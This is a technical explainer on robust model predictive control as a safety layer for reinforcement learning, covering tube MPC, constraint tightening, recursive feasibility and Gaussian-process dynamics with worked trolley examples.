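# Robust model predictive control as a safety layer for reinforcement learning: guarantees, Gaussian-process dynamics and their limits

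## Background: hard constraints and robust model predictive control

In reinforcement learning, a computer learns to control a system through trial and error. Robust model predictive control, an older method from control engineering, uses a mathematical model of the system to compute a plan at every time step. The plan leaves enough room for any model error up to a bound that the designer sets in advance. A safety filter, also called a safety layer, combines the two methods. It receives commands from the learned controller, passes safe ones on to the machine and changes unsafe ones. The version that Wabersich and Zeilinger introduced in *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (2018) changes unsafe commands as little as necessary.

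Learned controllers often perform better than hand-designed ones, but most are neural networks, and nobody can tell from a network's weights what it will command in a state that was not in its training data. A robust predictive controller is more cautious and comes with a proof that the system will satisfy its constraints at every future time step if every difference between the model and the real system stays inside a stated set. Much of the research concerns this condition, because someone has to specify the set, and a larger set leaves the system less freedom to perform its task.

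### Reinforcement learning and penalties

The system has a state x, a list of numbers such as the position and speed of a car. At each time step k the controller applies an action u, such as a braking force, and the next state depends on both, together with influences w that the controller cannot choose:

x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k), w(k))

A policy π is the rule that proposes an action in each state. Every step incurs a cost L(x, u). (Reinforcement learning researchers more often speak of a reward, which is the same quantity with its sign reversed.) The learning algorithm looks for the policy with the lowest expected total cost,

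J(π) = E[ L(x(0), u(0)) + γ L(x(1), u(1)) + γ² L(x(2), u(2)) + … ]

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later costs count for less. Algorithms pursue this in two main ways. Q-learning estimates a function Q(x, u), the expected total cost of taking action u in state x and acting optimally from then on, and the policy picks the action with the smallest Q. Policy gradient methods adjust the parameters of the policy directly, in whatever direction lowers J. Either way the algorithm works from observed transitions and can do without the equations of the system. It also has to explore, which means trying actions other than the one that currently looks best, because data gathered under one way of acting carry little information about the others.

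Suppose now that the car must never touch a wall. A large penalty for contact does not guarantee this. The algorithm learns about the penalty by driving into walls during training, which is tolerable in a simulator but much less so on a road. The trained policy can also go wrong in several ways, which Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) list in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*. It may exploit a detail the designer overlooked in the reward, fail in states unlike those of its training, or learn to avoid the penalty and ignore the task. Risking a collision may even be optimal. If a shortcut ends in a collision with probability q and the penalty is p, its expected penalty is p·q, and the optimal policy takes the shortcut whenever it saves more than that. Zanon and Gros (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Robust MPC*, write that a policy trained with penalties "tends to not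 violate the constraints".

In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) proved that, for systems without random disturbance, there is always a finite penalty above which every optimal controller avoids failure wherever failure is avoidable, without losing performance on the original constrained task. This helps to explain why penalties do well in many experiments, but it does not give an engineer a guarantee. The smallest sufficient penalty depends on the dynamics, and in many cases nobody can compute it. Because of discounting with γ = 0.95, for example, a crash twenty steps after the fatal decision weighs only 0.95²⁰, or 36%, of its nominal penalty at the moment of deciding, so a system that can take a long time to crash after the point of no return needs a much larger penalty. The theorem also covers only exactly optimal controllers and does not account for the errors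 of a trained approximation.

Many algorithms reward the policy for acting somewhat at random to aid exploration, which can make a penalty's safety guarantee approximate rather than exact. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) proves that in this setting a large enough penalty brings the optimal policy within any tolerance δ > 0 of full safety, but the result does not extend to δ = 0.

### The constraint and the safe set

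Control engineers write the limits of a system as an inequality h(x, u) ≤ 0. For the car, h could have one entry that turns positive when the car reaches the wall and another that turns positive when the command exceeds the strength of the brakes. The inequality is a poor test of safety because it covers only the present step.

A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 8 metres per second squared needs 20²/(2·8) = 25 metres to stop. At 20 metres from a wall, it still satisfies every constraint in h, because it has not hit anything and its brakes are working within their range, but it can no longer avoid a crash. Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, therefore distinguish the constraint from the safe set S(x), which contains the actions in state x after which the controller can still satisfy the constraint forever.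 At 100 metres from the wall, S(x) contains almost every action the driver could take in the next instant. At 25 metres it contains only full braking, and at 20 metres it is empty. Massiani and colleagues call the set of states from which some controller can avoid failure forever the viability kernel, after viability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies such sets.

A filter that checked only h would therefore detect a violation only once it was too late to prevent it. The filter has to check whether an action is in S(x), but for most systems of interest nobody can compute S(x) exactly. It can use an approximation if it meets the requirement that Krasowski and colleagues state for any verification method, which is that it may reject safe actions but must never accept unsafe ones. Predictive control meets this requirement without describing S(x). It accepts an action if it can find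 a complete plan that begins with that action, satisfies the constraints whatever disturbances occur, and ends in a state from which the controller can keep the system safe.

### Three grades of safety

Papers in this field use "safe" for claims of very different strength. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021), a review covering both control theory and reinforcement learning, sorts these claims into three grades.

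Soft constraints discourage violations but do not rule them out. The designer can either relax h(x, u) ≤ 0 to h(x, u) ≤ ε and penalise every positive ε, as in the penalty method, or bound the expected total violation over a whole run. With such a bound, a violation in one run can be offset by compliance elsewhere.

A probabilistic guarantee is a proof that the constraint holds with at least a stated probability p:

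Pr( h(x(k), u(k)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ p

The formula applies to each time step separately. With p = 0.99 and independent steps, the chance of getting through a hundred steps without a violation is only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Other papers give one probability for the entire run, which is a much stronger claim, so comparing two probabilistic results requires checking whether each probability covers a single step or the entire run.

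A hard guarantee is a proof that h(x(k), u(k)) ≤ 0 at every time step for every disturbance in a stated set, not just with high probability. It requires a model that covers everything the real system can do, including whatever the designer does not know about it. Krasowski and colleagues state that methods with hard guarantees are not applicable without such a model. They recommend probabilistic methods when one cannot bound measurement errors, modelling errors and disturbances by sets.

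### Prediction without and with disturbance

A model predictive controller measures the state and uses a model to predict where a sequence of N future actions would lead, where N is called the horizon. It searches for the sequence that minimizes an objective function while satisfying all the constraints. It applies only the first action of that sequence, then repeats the computation at the next step from the newly measured state.

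A trolley on a two-metre track will serve as the example throughout. Its position x runs from −1 to 1, the controller can move it by at most half a metre per step, and gusts of wind shift it by at most ten centimetres:

x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k) + w(k), with |x| ≤ 1, |u| ≤ 0.5, |w| ≤ 0.1

If the task favours positions far to the right, a controller at x = 0.7 that ignores the wind will choose u = 0.3 and predict that the trolley will stop at exactly 1. A gust of 0.1 then puts the trolley at 1.1, off the track, and the next optimisation has no solution because its starting point already breaks the limit. Control engineers were familiar with this effect of disturbances on constrained predictive control by the time Chisci, Rossiter and Zappa (2001) addressed it for linear systems in *Systems with persistent disturbances*.

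If the controller enforced the limits separately for every possible sequence of gusts, then with two extreme gusts per step and a horizon of 20 it would have to handle 2²⁰ sequences, about a million, within each time step. Chisci and colleagues instead tightened the constraints of an otherwise ordinary predictive controller. The designer computes the tightening once, beforehand, so the optimisation that runs on the machine is hardly larger than the ordinary controller's.

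### The tube

The method begins with a linear model whose errors all go into one term,

x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k) + w(k), with w(k) in W

where A and B are known matrices and W is the disturbance set, a bounded set assumed to contain every difference between the real next state and the prediction. Wind belongs in w, and so does friction that the model leaves out, or any curvature in the true dynamics that a linear model misses. Dropping w gives the nominal model, on which the controller plans. Write z for the planned states and v for the planned actions:

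z(k+1) = A z(k) + B v(k)

The real state will drift away from z. To limit the drift, the plan includes a simple correction: in place of v(k), the controller would apply u(k) = v(k) − K(x(k) − z(k)), where K is a fixed feedback gain that pushes the real state back towards the planned one. Subtract the nominal model from the real one, and the error e = x − z turns out to follow its own equation, in which the plan no longer appears:

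e(k+1) = (A − BK) e(k) + w(k)

Since w can be anything in W, the error at step k can be anything in a set E(k), and these sets obey the same recursion:

E(0) = {0}, E(k+1) = (A − BK) E(k) + W

Here, the sum of two sets is the set of all sums of one element from each. The sets E(k), placed around the planned states, form a tube that must contain the real state if every disturbance is in W.

For the trolley, A = B = 1. With K = 0.5, each error halves before the next gust adds at most 0.1. The radius of the tube therefore grows from 0 to 0.1, then to 0.5·0.1 + 0.1 = 0.15, then to 0.175, and approaches 0.2 without exceeding it. Without feedback, the radius would grow by 0.1 per step and reach the half-width of the track after ten steps, so no plan longer than ten steps could exist.

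Constraint tightening makes the limits on the plan stricter to allow for the tube. If the real position can be up to 0.15 away from the planned one, the plan must stay at least 0.15 from the end of the track. The planned actions must also leave enough force for the correction −K e, which for the trolley means a reserve of half the tube radius.

| Step k | Tube radius | Limit on planned position | Limit on planned action |
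|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.425 |
| 3 | 0.175 | 0.825 | 0.4125 |
| k → ∞ | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

### The terminal set

A plan that satisfies the constraints for N steps may still make a later violation unavoidable. For example, a plan that ends with the car at full speed just short of the wall satisfies every constraint within its horizon. The controller therefore requires the plan to end in a terminal set X_f, where a known simple controller keeps the system safe from then on. If that simple controller is the feedback u = −Kx, X_f must satisfy three conditions: it lies within the state limits, the action −Kx is within the action limits for every x in X_f, and the next state (A − BK)x + w is in X_f for every x in X_f and every w in W.

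For the trolley, the whole track [−1, 1] meets the conditions. The action −0.5x never exceeds 0.5 in size, and the next position 0.5x + w is at most 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 from the centre. The controller has to shrink this limit by the tube, as it does the others, so a plan with horizon 3 must end within 0.825 of the centre.

The choice of gain trades tube width against the size of the terminal set. With K = 1, the feedback would cancel each error within one step and the tube radius would stay at 0.1. But the simple controller u = −x would exceed the permitted force whenever the trolley was more than half a metre from the centre, so the terminal set would shrink to [−0.5, 0.5]. A gain of 0.5 doubles the tube width but keeps the whole track in the terminal set.

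### Why a solution now means a solution later

The optimisation at each step is now complete. Starting from z(0) = x, the controller looks for the cheapest plan such that

- z(i) + e is within the state limits and v(i) − K e within the action limits, for every e in E(i) and every i from 0 to N−1;
- z(N) + e is in X_f, for every e in E(N).

The property to prove is recursive feasibility, which means that if the optimisation has a solution now, it has one at every later step. The proof constructs the later solution explicitly. Aswani, Gonzalez and colleagues (2011) give the full proof in *Provably Safe and Robust Learning-Based Model Predictive Control*, following a lemma by Chisci and colleagues.

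Let F stand for A − BK. The controller has found a feasible plan and applied its first action v(0). The disturbance was some w in W, so the real state is now z(1) + w. Take the old plan, drop its first step, and correct what remains by the feedback:

z′(i) = z(i+1) + Fⁱ w, for i = 0, …, N−1

v′(i) = v(i+1) − K Fⁱ w, for i = 0, …, N−2

This is a trajectory of the nominal model. It starts at the real state because F⁰w = w, and substituting z′(i) and v′(i) into A z′ + B v′ gives z(i+2) + Fⁱ⁺¹ w, which is z′(i+1). The last action is missing, so the simple controller supplies v′(N−1) = −K z′(N−1), which gives z′(N) = F z′(N−1).

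We still have to check the state and action limits. Unrolling the recursion for the tube gives E(i+1) = E(i) + FⁱW, where FⁱW is the set containing the correction Fⁱw. The old plan kept z(i+1) inside the state limits with margin E(i+1). The correction takes at most FⁱW from this margin, leaving the E(i) that the new problem requires at step i. The same argument, with the sets multiplied by −K, shows that the actions stay within their limits up to step N−2.

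The end of the horizon is handled by the terminal set. The old plan had z(N) + e in X_f for every e in E(N), so by the same reasoning z′(N−1) + e is in X_f for every e in E(N−1). Because X_f lies within the state limits, the state at step N−1 is within its limits. The action there is also within its limits, since v′(N−1) − K e equals −K(z′(N−1) + e), the simple controller's action at a point of X_f. For the final state, any error in E(N) has the form F e + w′ with e in E(N−1) and w′ in W, so z′(N) plus this error equals F(z′(N−1) + e) + w′. This is the simple controller's next state from a point of X_f under a disturbance from W, so it is in X_f by the third condition on the terminal set. The new plan is therefore feasible. The real state z(1) + w is also within its limits, because the old plan kept z(1) inside them by the margin E(1) = W. Repeating the argument at each step gives the hard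 guarantee for all time.

In a numerical example, the trolley is at 0.8, the horizon is 3, and the task pulls to the right as before. One feasible plan has the actions 0.1, −0.05 and −0.025 and the positions 0.9, 0.85 and 0.825, each exactly at its tightened limit. The controller applies 0.1, and the worst gust carries the trolley past 0.9 to 1, the end of the track. The corrections Fⁱw are 0.1, 0.05 and 0.025, so the shifted plan starts at 1 and passes through 0.9 and 0.85, with actions −0.1 and −0.05. It then adds the action −0.5·0.85 = −0.425, which ends it at 0.425. The position limits are 1, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.825, and the limit on the size of the last action is 0.425. The plan satisfies them all, with its first three positions and last action exactly at their limits and its last position below its limit.

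In this small example, the tightening also excludes no safe actions. From any position x on the track, the controller can find a plan starting with action u exactly when |u| ≤ 0.5 and |x + u| ≤ 0.9, and these are all the actions that are truly safe. In larger systems, the predictive controller usually accepts only part of the safe set.

Later work relies on two properties of the proof. First, it requires only a feasible plan, not an optimal one, so a controller whose solver runs out of time can use the shifted plan instead. Second, it does not depend on the cost function, so the designer can optimise for saving energy, tracking a target or staying close to a learned policy's proposal without changing the guarantee.

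### Two versions of the tube

Around the same time a second group developed a variant. It reached its standard form in *Robust model predictive control of constrained linear systems with bounded disturbances* (Mayne, Seron and Raković, 2005), which lets the nominal plan start away from the measured state, so long as that state lies in the tube around the plan's starting point. The controller applies v(0) − K(x − z(0)). The tube has its final width from the first step, 0.2 for the trolley, so the tightened limits are 0.8 for positions and 0.4 for actions at every step.

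*On the Similarity Between Two Popular Tube MPC Formulations* (Zanon and Gros, 2021) proves that every plan feasible under the later version, by Mayne and colleagues, corresponds to a feasible plan under the earlier one, by Chisci and colleagues, but not the reverse. The trolley shows the difference. At x = 0.4 the earlier version permits the full action 0.5, because the planned next position 0.9 is allowed. In the later version the applied action is v − 0.5(0.4 − z), with v at most 0.4 and z + v at most 0.8. Its largest value is 0.4, reached at z = 0.4 and v = 0.4, which is a fifth less than the full action. In Zanon and Gros's two-dimensional simulation, the later version likewise could not apply the full action −1 at the first step, and the two trajectories diverged there, although they found that the two controllers compute the same action in most cases.

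One advantage of the later version is that its tightening is a single fixed computation, though it needs the limiting tube, or an outer approximation of it, explicitly. It also came with a simple proof that the system settles down, in which the optimal cost serves as a Lyapunov function, a quantity that decreases at each step until the state reaches a small set around the target. For the trolley that set is [−0.2, 0.2], the smallest possible under this feedback given the gusts. Zanon and Gros have since constructed such a function for the earlier version. Both versions give the same hard guarantee that the constraints are satisfied.

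Both also fail if W is too small, because the guarantee is void from the first disturbance outside it. For example, a gust of 0.15 pushes a trolley whose plan leads to 0.9 to 1.05 instead. Noisy measurements are easier to handle, since a designer who can bound the noise can add that bound to W. Determining W is harder. Zanon and Gros pointed out in 2019 that a finite set of data can never prove that a bounded disturbance set is correct without further assumptions about the system.

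### A learned model for performance only

Robust predictive control in this form does not learn. The nominal model stays as the designer made it, however much data the machine collects, and a crude model means a crude plan. Aswani and colleagues, whose paper appeared in the journal *Automatica* in 2013, found a way to bring learning in without touching the proof. They describe the true system as

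x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k) + g(x(k), u(k))

where g is everything the linear model misses, and they assume that g always lies in a known set W. Their controller keeps two models and predicts with both from the same sequence of actions. One is the nominal model with its tube, its tightened limits and its terminal set, exactly as above. The other adds a learned estimate of g, which they call the oracle, and the controller evaluates the cost on this second prediction. It thus chooses the plan that looks best according to the data, from among the plans that are safe according to the fixed model.

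The proof of recursive feasibility does not involve the cost, so it holds for any oracle, even one that is badly wrong or changes at every step. A poor oracle can make the machine wasteful or slow, but the machine will still stay within its limits as long as g stays in W.

Aswani and colleagues give two reasons for not using the learned model in the constraints. First, a controller can perform arbitrarily badly when its learned model differs from the truth, and basing the constraints on the nominal model protects them from that. Second, if all one knows about the oracle is that its values lie in some set P, the worst-case gap between the learned model and the truth is W enlarged by P. Switching the constraints to the learned model would then widen the tube, unless the learning came with a bound on its own error. If the trolley's oracle can return any value between −0.1 and 0.1, for example,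 the error bound doubles to 0.2 and the tube approaches a radius of 0.4.

The constraints hold whatever the oracle predicts, but the proof of stability near the target assumes that the oracle is continuous and suitably small. The proposed estimator always stays within W. It is a weighted average of the model errors observed near the current state and action, with a little extra weight on zero. Since every observed error lies in W, and W is convex and contains zero, the average also lies in W. If the data come to cover the relevant states and actions densely enough, the controller's actions provably converge in probability to those of a predictive controller that knows the true dynamics and is subject to the same tightened constraints. The user is responsible for gathering such data.

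The experiments provide evidence mostly about performance. In a single room on the Berkeley campus, the controller estimated the heat from people, equipment and sunlight from the thermostat's temperature readings alone. It used up to 30% less energy than the existing thermostat control on warm days and up to 70% less on cooler days. A variant in a seven-floor office building saved an average of 1.5 megawatt-hours a day. A quadrotor helicopter under the same kind of control caught ping-pong balls that a person threw to it.

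To test the safety claim, the researchers deliberately made the quadrotor's learning algorithm unstable, so that it learned a false model. The controller still kept the quadrotor from crashing. This is good evidence that separating the two models works on real hardware. It is weaker evidence about W, because a flight without a crash does not show that the bound was right. In their simulation of a jet engine compressor, the researchers derived W from the true nonlinear equations and added a subjectively chosen safety margin. An engineer who needs learning because the true equations are unknown cannot do that. The researchers call the assumption of a bounded g unrestrictive, because any continuous function on a bounded set is bounded. This correctly establishes that some W exists, but not how large it is. To set W in practice, they suggest using the errors left over after fitting the model.

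The fixed set W also limits performance, however much data the controller collects. Suppose the wind on the trolley's track blows steadily at −0.08 and the oracle learns this perfectly. The controller then predicts every position correctly, but it still cannot plan a nominal next position beyond 0.9, because the constraints allow for a gust of +0.1 that never comes. The trolley therefore gets no further than 0.82 on a track that ends at 1. Robust adaptive predictive control, a related line of research, aims to recover such losses by updating the uncertainty description as data arrive. *Planning to Learn* (2026), a paper in that line on real-time control with graphics processors, still cites the work of Aswani and colleagues. To recover the lost 18 centimetres safely, the trolley's controller would need a bound on its learned model's error at each state and action, and would have to tighten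 its constraints by that bound instead of by W.

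## Gaussian-process models in predictive control, from 2014

A Gaussian process could provide such a bound. It is a probability distribution over functions. Given some measurements of an unknown function, it provides a predicted value and a standard deviation at every point. The standard deviation is small near the measurements and grows away from them. According to the survey *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (Scampicchio, Arcari and colleagues, 2025), control researchers adopted Gaussian processes because they work with little data, can represent nonlinear functions and leave few choices to the designer. In an early use in safe control, Akametalu and colleagues (2014) combined a Gaussian process with reachability analysis, which computes all the states a system can reach. *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement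 Learning* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2019) cites this method among its predecessors.

### The posterior mean and variance

Write z for a state and action together, and g(z) for the unknown function. The controller has N measurements yᵢ = g(zᵢ) + noise, where the noise has variance λ². The designer chooses a kernel, a function that says how strongly the values of g at two points are related. The usual choice is the squared-exponential kernel,

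k(z, z′) = s² exp( −|z − z′|² / (2ℓ²) )

where s is the typical size of g and ℓ is the distance over which its values stay similar. The predicted mean and variance are then

μ(z) = k(z)ᵀ (K + λ²I)⁻¹ y

σ²(z) = k(z, z) − k(z)ᵀ (K + λ²I)⁻¹ k(z)

Here y is the list of measurements, k(z) lists the kernel values between z and each data point, K holds the kernel values between every pair of data points, and I is the identity matrix.

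The mean is a weighted sum of the measurements. The vector k(z) gives nearby points more weight, the matrix inverse keeps a cluster of almost identical points from being counted repeatedly, and λ² reduces the weight of noisy data. In the second formula, k(z, z) is the variance before any data, and the other term is the amount by which the data reduce it.

Suppose the wind on the trolley's track depends on position, with s = 5 cm, ℓ = 50 cm and λ = 1 cm. The controller has measured the wind once, at the centre, as −8 cm per step.

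| Position | Predicted wind | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | −7.7 cm | 1.0 cm |
| 0.5 m | −4.7 cm | 4.0 cm |
| 1 m | −1.0 cm | 5.0 cm |

Two standard deviations come to 2 cm at the centre and about 10 cm at the end of the track, where there are no data. The fixed disturbance set allowed 10 cm everywhere.

The formula for the variance does not include the measurements y, so the standard deviation depends on the kernel and on where the controller has measured. It stays small even if the measurements are inconsistent with the kernel. Designers usually fit s, ℓ and λ to the data, which partly corrects this, but Scampicchio and colleagues warn that the fit can get stuck in a poor local optimum. Whether some multiple of σ bounds the error depends on further assumptions about g.

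The method also requires a lot of computation, because the work of factorising K grows with the cube of N. Maiworm, Limon and Findeisen (2019), in *Online learning-based Model Predictive Control with Gaussian Process Models and Stability Guarantees*, note that even a few data points can make the controller's optimisation problem very nonlinear, so the solver may return a poor plan or none.

### A learned correction to the nominal model

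Engineers seldom have to learn a system from nothing. Hewing, Kabzan and Zeilinger (2017), in *Cautious Model Predictive Control using Gaussian Process Regression*, keep a known nominal model f and let the Gaussian process learn only what it misses:

x(k+1) = f(z(k)) + B_d g(z(k)) + B_d w(k)

Here z(k) again combines the state x(k) and the action u(k), and the matrix B_d determines which parts of the state the unknown function affects. Each transition supplies a data point, the difference between the state the system reached and the state f predicted. With the nominal model, the machine can run roughly before there are any data, and the designer can compute a stabilising feedback. The nominal model also leaves less to learn. For an underwater vehicle, Hewing and colleagues learned only the friction of the water, as a function of two velocities.

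The structure resembles that of Aswani and colleagues, who added a learned term to a linear model. They used that term only in the cost function. Here the mean and the standard deviation also enter the constraints, so safety depends on the quality of the learned model.

### Predicting more than one step

When the present state is known, the model predicts a normal distribution for the next state. To predict the state after that, it must evaluate an uncertain function at an uncertain point. The resulting distribution is generally not normal (it can have two peaks), and no general formula exists for it.

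Hewing and colleagues approximate it by a normal distribution anyway, at every step. They replace the functions by their tangents at the predicted mean. For a one-dimensional state with B_d = 1, this gives a mean m and a variance v that follow

m(i+1) = f(m(i), u(i)) + μ(m(i), u(i))

v(i+1) = a² v(i) + σ²(m(i), u(i)) + λ²

where a is the slope of f + μ with respect to the state, including the effect of any feedback. The first term of v carries the old uncertainty forward, the second adds the model's uncertainty at the new point, and the third adds the noise. As in a tube, feedback that makes a smaller keeps the uncertainty from building up. A costlier alternative, moment matching, computes the exact mean and variance of the next state for a normally distributed input, which is possible for the squared-exponential kernel. It still replaces the true distribution by a normal one.

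The formula for v also wrongly treats the model's error at each step as an independent random draw, but one fixed function causes all of the errors. If the model underestimates the wind at the trolley's position by 3 cm, it will probably underestimate it by nearly as much at the next step, because the trolley will have hardly moved.

*On Simulation and Trajectory Prediction with Gaussian Process Dynamics* (Hewing, Arcari and colleagues, 2019) shows the effect on the system x(k+1) = 0.95 x(k) + θ + w(k). θ has standard deviation s and is either an unknown constant or a new random value at every step. The constant contributes s(1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + …) to the spread of the state, which approaches 20s. The changing values partly cancel, so their contribution approaches about 3.2s. A Gaussian process can assign the same mean and variance to every point in both cases, so a method that assumes independent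 errors predicts the smaller spread for both.

One remedy in the same paper is to draw a random next state, add it to the data as if the controller had measured it, draw the following state from the updated model, and so on. This samples from the true distribution of trajectories, but the computation grows with the cube of the horizon. Another remedy needs less computation. It keeps the linearisation but includes the correlations between steps. It was almost exact for the constant offset but clearly wrong when the unknown quantity was a gain that multiplies the state. *The Past Does Matter* (Ridderbusch, Ober-Blöbaum and Goulart, 2022) identifies the same mistaken assumption in earlier work on propagating uncertainty and proposes a piecewise linear approximation for continuous-time models.

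### Chance constraints

A normal distribution has no bounded support, so no margin can exclude every violation. Cautious control therefore imposes chance constraints, which require the state to be within its limits with at least a probability p. For the end of the trolley's track this becomes

m(i) + c √v(i) ≤ 1

where c is 2 for p = 97.7% and 2.33 for p = 99%. This is constraint tightening again, except that the margin now shrinks wherever the controller has data.

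In simulation, Hewing and colleagues had the underwater vehicle follow a pitch target that changed to 30 degrees, back to zero and then to 45, without falling more than 10 degrees below it. The controller started with no information about the friction and kept only 30 data points at a time. It performed better than a linear predictive controller, which broke the 10-degree limit at both upward changes. The researchers also raced miniature cars, with the controller running every 20 milliseconds, and report better performance and safety than with the nominal model alone.

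These results show that the learned uncertainty is useful, but no proof covers the real trajectory. Hewing and colleagues say that they choose practical approximations "at the cost of strict guarantees". They do not bound the error of the linearisation or the normal approximation. The probability p describes the approximate distribution, not the one system that the controller is driving. Their optimisation also has no terminal set, so a plan that meets every chance constraint can lead to a state from which no further plan exists. Many applications are even less cautious and, according to Scampicchio and colleagues, impose the constraints only on the predicted mean.

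Even with exact distributions, the constraint would limit the probability of a violation only at each step, not over the whole run. At the 97.7% that Hewing and colleagues used for the vehicle, the chance of no violation in 100 independent steps is about 10%, compared with 37% at 99%. If the designer does not know how the steps depend on each other, adding up the violation probabilities gives a safe upper bound on the total risk. Guaranteeing 99% safety over 100 steps this way requires a violation probability of 0.01% per step, which raises c from 2.33 to 3.72 and makes the margin 60% wider. No fixed, nonzero probability per step is small enough for this bound to guarantee safety over a run of unlimited length.

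Because one function causes all the errors, a single bound on that function can cover the whole run. A uniform error bound gives a band around the predicted mean that contains the true function at every point with probability 1 − δ. A controller that is robust against every function in the band then keeps the system safe over the whole run with at least that probability. This holds for any number of steps, because whether the band contains the function does not change from one step to the next. Scampicchio and colleagues call such methods robust in probability.

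Maiworm and colleagues predict with only the mean of the Gaussian process. They prove that, if a deterministic bound on the model error exists, the constraints hold and bounded model errors have bounded effects. Scampicchio and colleagues object that an earlier version of this scheme assumes the error bound without giving a way to compute it.

### Ellipsoids and a return path

Koller and colleagues built a complete controller on a band of this kind. They published a first version in 2018, and the 2019 paper adds a second way of propagating the uncertainty, a reinforcement learning task and more experiments. Their theorem has four main assumptions:

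- With probability at least 1 − δ, the error |g(z) − μ(z)| is at most β σ(z) at all the points the planner uses, throughout the operation of the system. This holds for a known β if g has a bounded RKHS norm, a measure of a function's complexity relative to the kernel.
- The designer knows how fast g and the slope of the nominal model can change.
- There is a terminal set with a backup controller that keeps the system within its constraints for ever. In 2018 the system also had to remain in the terminal set itself, a condition that the later version drops.
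- The system has no random disturbance, and the planner knows its exact state. The measurements used for learning may be noisy.

The planner encloses all the states the system could be in at a given step in an ellipsoid. To find the next ellipsoid, it linearises the nominal model at the centre, adds the predicted mean there, and maps the old ellipsoid through the result. It then enlarges the new ellipsoid to cover everything this calculation neglects. In each coordinate, the neglected part is at most

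β σ + L_g r + ½ L_f r²

where σ is the standard deviation at the centre, r is the distance from the centre to the farthest point of the old ellipsoid, L_g limits how fast g changes, and L_f limits how fast the slope of f changes.

For the trolley, the ellipsoid is an interval and L_f is zero. The feedback gain is 0.5, there are no gusts, and βσ stays at 2 cm. With L_g = 0.2, the radius follows r(i+1) = 0.5 r(i) + 0.2 r(i) + 2 cm. It grows from 2 cm to 3.4 cm, then 4.4 cm, and levels off below 7 cm. With L_g = 0.6, each radius is 1.1 times the last plus 2 cm, so the radius passes 30 cm after ten steps and keeps growing exponentially.

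The controller accepts a plan only if every ellipsoid lies within the state limits, the actions under feedback stay within the action limits, and the last ellipsoid lies in the terminal set. Koller and colleagues cannot prove recursive feasibility, partly because the problem is nonlinear and the system may leave the terminal set. Their controller therefore stores the last accepted plan, which leads back to that set. If the next optimisation fails, the controller follows the stored plan and switches to the backup controller at its end. By the theorem, the system then satisfies all constraints at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. The guarantee covers the whole run but is probabilistic, since it does not cover the case where the true function lies outside the band.

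For performance, the controller plans a second, longer trajectory with the usual normal approximation, and requires both trajectories to begin with the same action. Koller and colleagues prefer this to changing an already proposed action as little as possible to make it safe. In their counterexample, the state is a whole number that must not become negative, and the actions are −1, 0 and 1. The best safe state is 1, but from state 0 a policy that ignores the constraint would move to −1. The nearest safe action is 0, so a minimal correction leaves the system at 0 forever.

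They tested the method in simulation, on a cart that had to carry an upright pole along a rail to a point 40 cm before the rail's end. They ran each setting for eight episodes and repeated this six times. They compared the method with cautious control under chance constraints, and calculated the cost only from the runs that did not fail.

| Steps in the performance plan | Cautious control: failures | Cautious control: cost | Koller and colleagues: failures | Koller and colleagues: cost |
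|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87.5% | 282 | 0% | over 1000 |
| 10 | 10.4% | 164 | 0% | 661 |
| 15 | 18.7% | 153 | 0% | 163 |

Cautious control with a short horizon took actions whose consequences came after the end of its plan. When the horizon was long, its solver often found no solution, and it had no stored plan to fall back on. The return path reduced performance a great deal when performance plans were short, but only a little when they were longest.

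The experiment supports the return path more than the theorem. Koller and colleagues set β to 2 because the theoretical value can be conservative, so the stated probability does not apply to these runs. They also computed the backup controller from the true equations, which an engineer who needs to learn the dynamics would not have. Zero failures in 48 runs is statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6%.

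The ellipsoids also limit how far ahead the controller can plan safely. In a task that involved exploring a pendulum's dynamics, a return path of four steps gave the most information, and at five the uncertainty at the end of the plan was too large. Scampicchio and colleagues consider the method rigorous but overly conservative, because it encloses one ellipsoid in another at every step and uses a single worst-case rate of change for the whole function. The method also ignores the correlation between errors, which here makes the ellipsoids larger than necessary. They include cases that no single function can produce, such as the wind at one spot being as strong as possible at one step and as weak as possible at the next.

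### Sampling whole functions

*Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) addresses this objection by drawing complete functions at random from the Gaussian process. The controller simulates the same sequence of actions under each function. The function stays fixed throughout a simulation, so the errors are correctly correlated.

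A finite sample will almost certainly not contain the true function, but it may contain one close to it. Their first theorem says how many draws are enough. If g has an RKHS norm below a known bound, then with probability at least 1 − δ at least one of N sampled functions is within ε of g at every point, provided that

N ≥ log(δ/2) / log(1 − q), with q = exp( −C − φ(ε) )

The number q is a lower bound on the chance that a single draw is close enough to the true function. It is the product of exp(−φ(ε)) and exp(−C). The first factor is the chance that a random function from the original Gaussian process, before any data, stays within ε of zero everywhere. A draw made after seeing the data is at least as likely to stay that close to the predicted mean. Measuring closeness to the true function instead of the mean multiplies the chance by at least exp(−C), where the controller can compute C from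 the data and the norm bound. All N draws miss with probability at most (1 − q)ᴺ, and the formula makes this at most δ/2. The other δ/2 covers the possibility that C is too small. For δ = 1%, q = 0.1 requires 51 draws and q = 0.001 about 5,300.

The theorem, unlike the scenario approach (an older sampling method), does not assume that the true function was drawn from the same distribution as the samples. But the number of draws, N, rises steeply as ε shrinks. It grows somewhat faster than any fixed power of 1/ε for the squared-exponential kernel, and exponentially for the rougher Matérn kernels, where halving ε roughly squares N in some cases.

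The controller builds a reachable set by surrounding each simulated trajectory with balls that cover the remaining error ε and a disturbance of known maximum size. The balls start much smaller than the full model uncertainty, but they still grow at each step like a worst-case tube. Their growth rate depends on how strongly the dynamics amplify differences. The union of the balls contains the real trajectory with probability at least 1 − δ.

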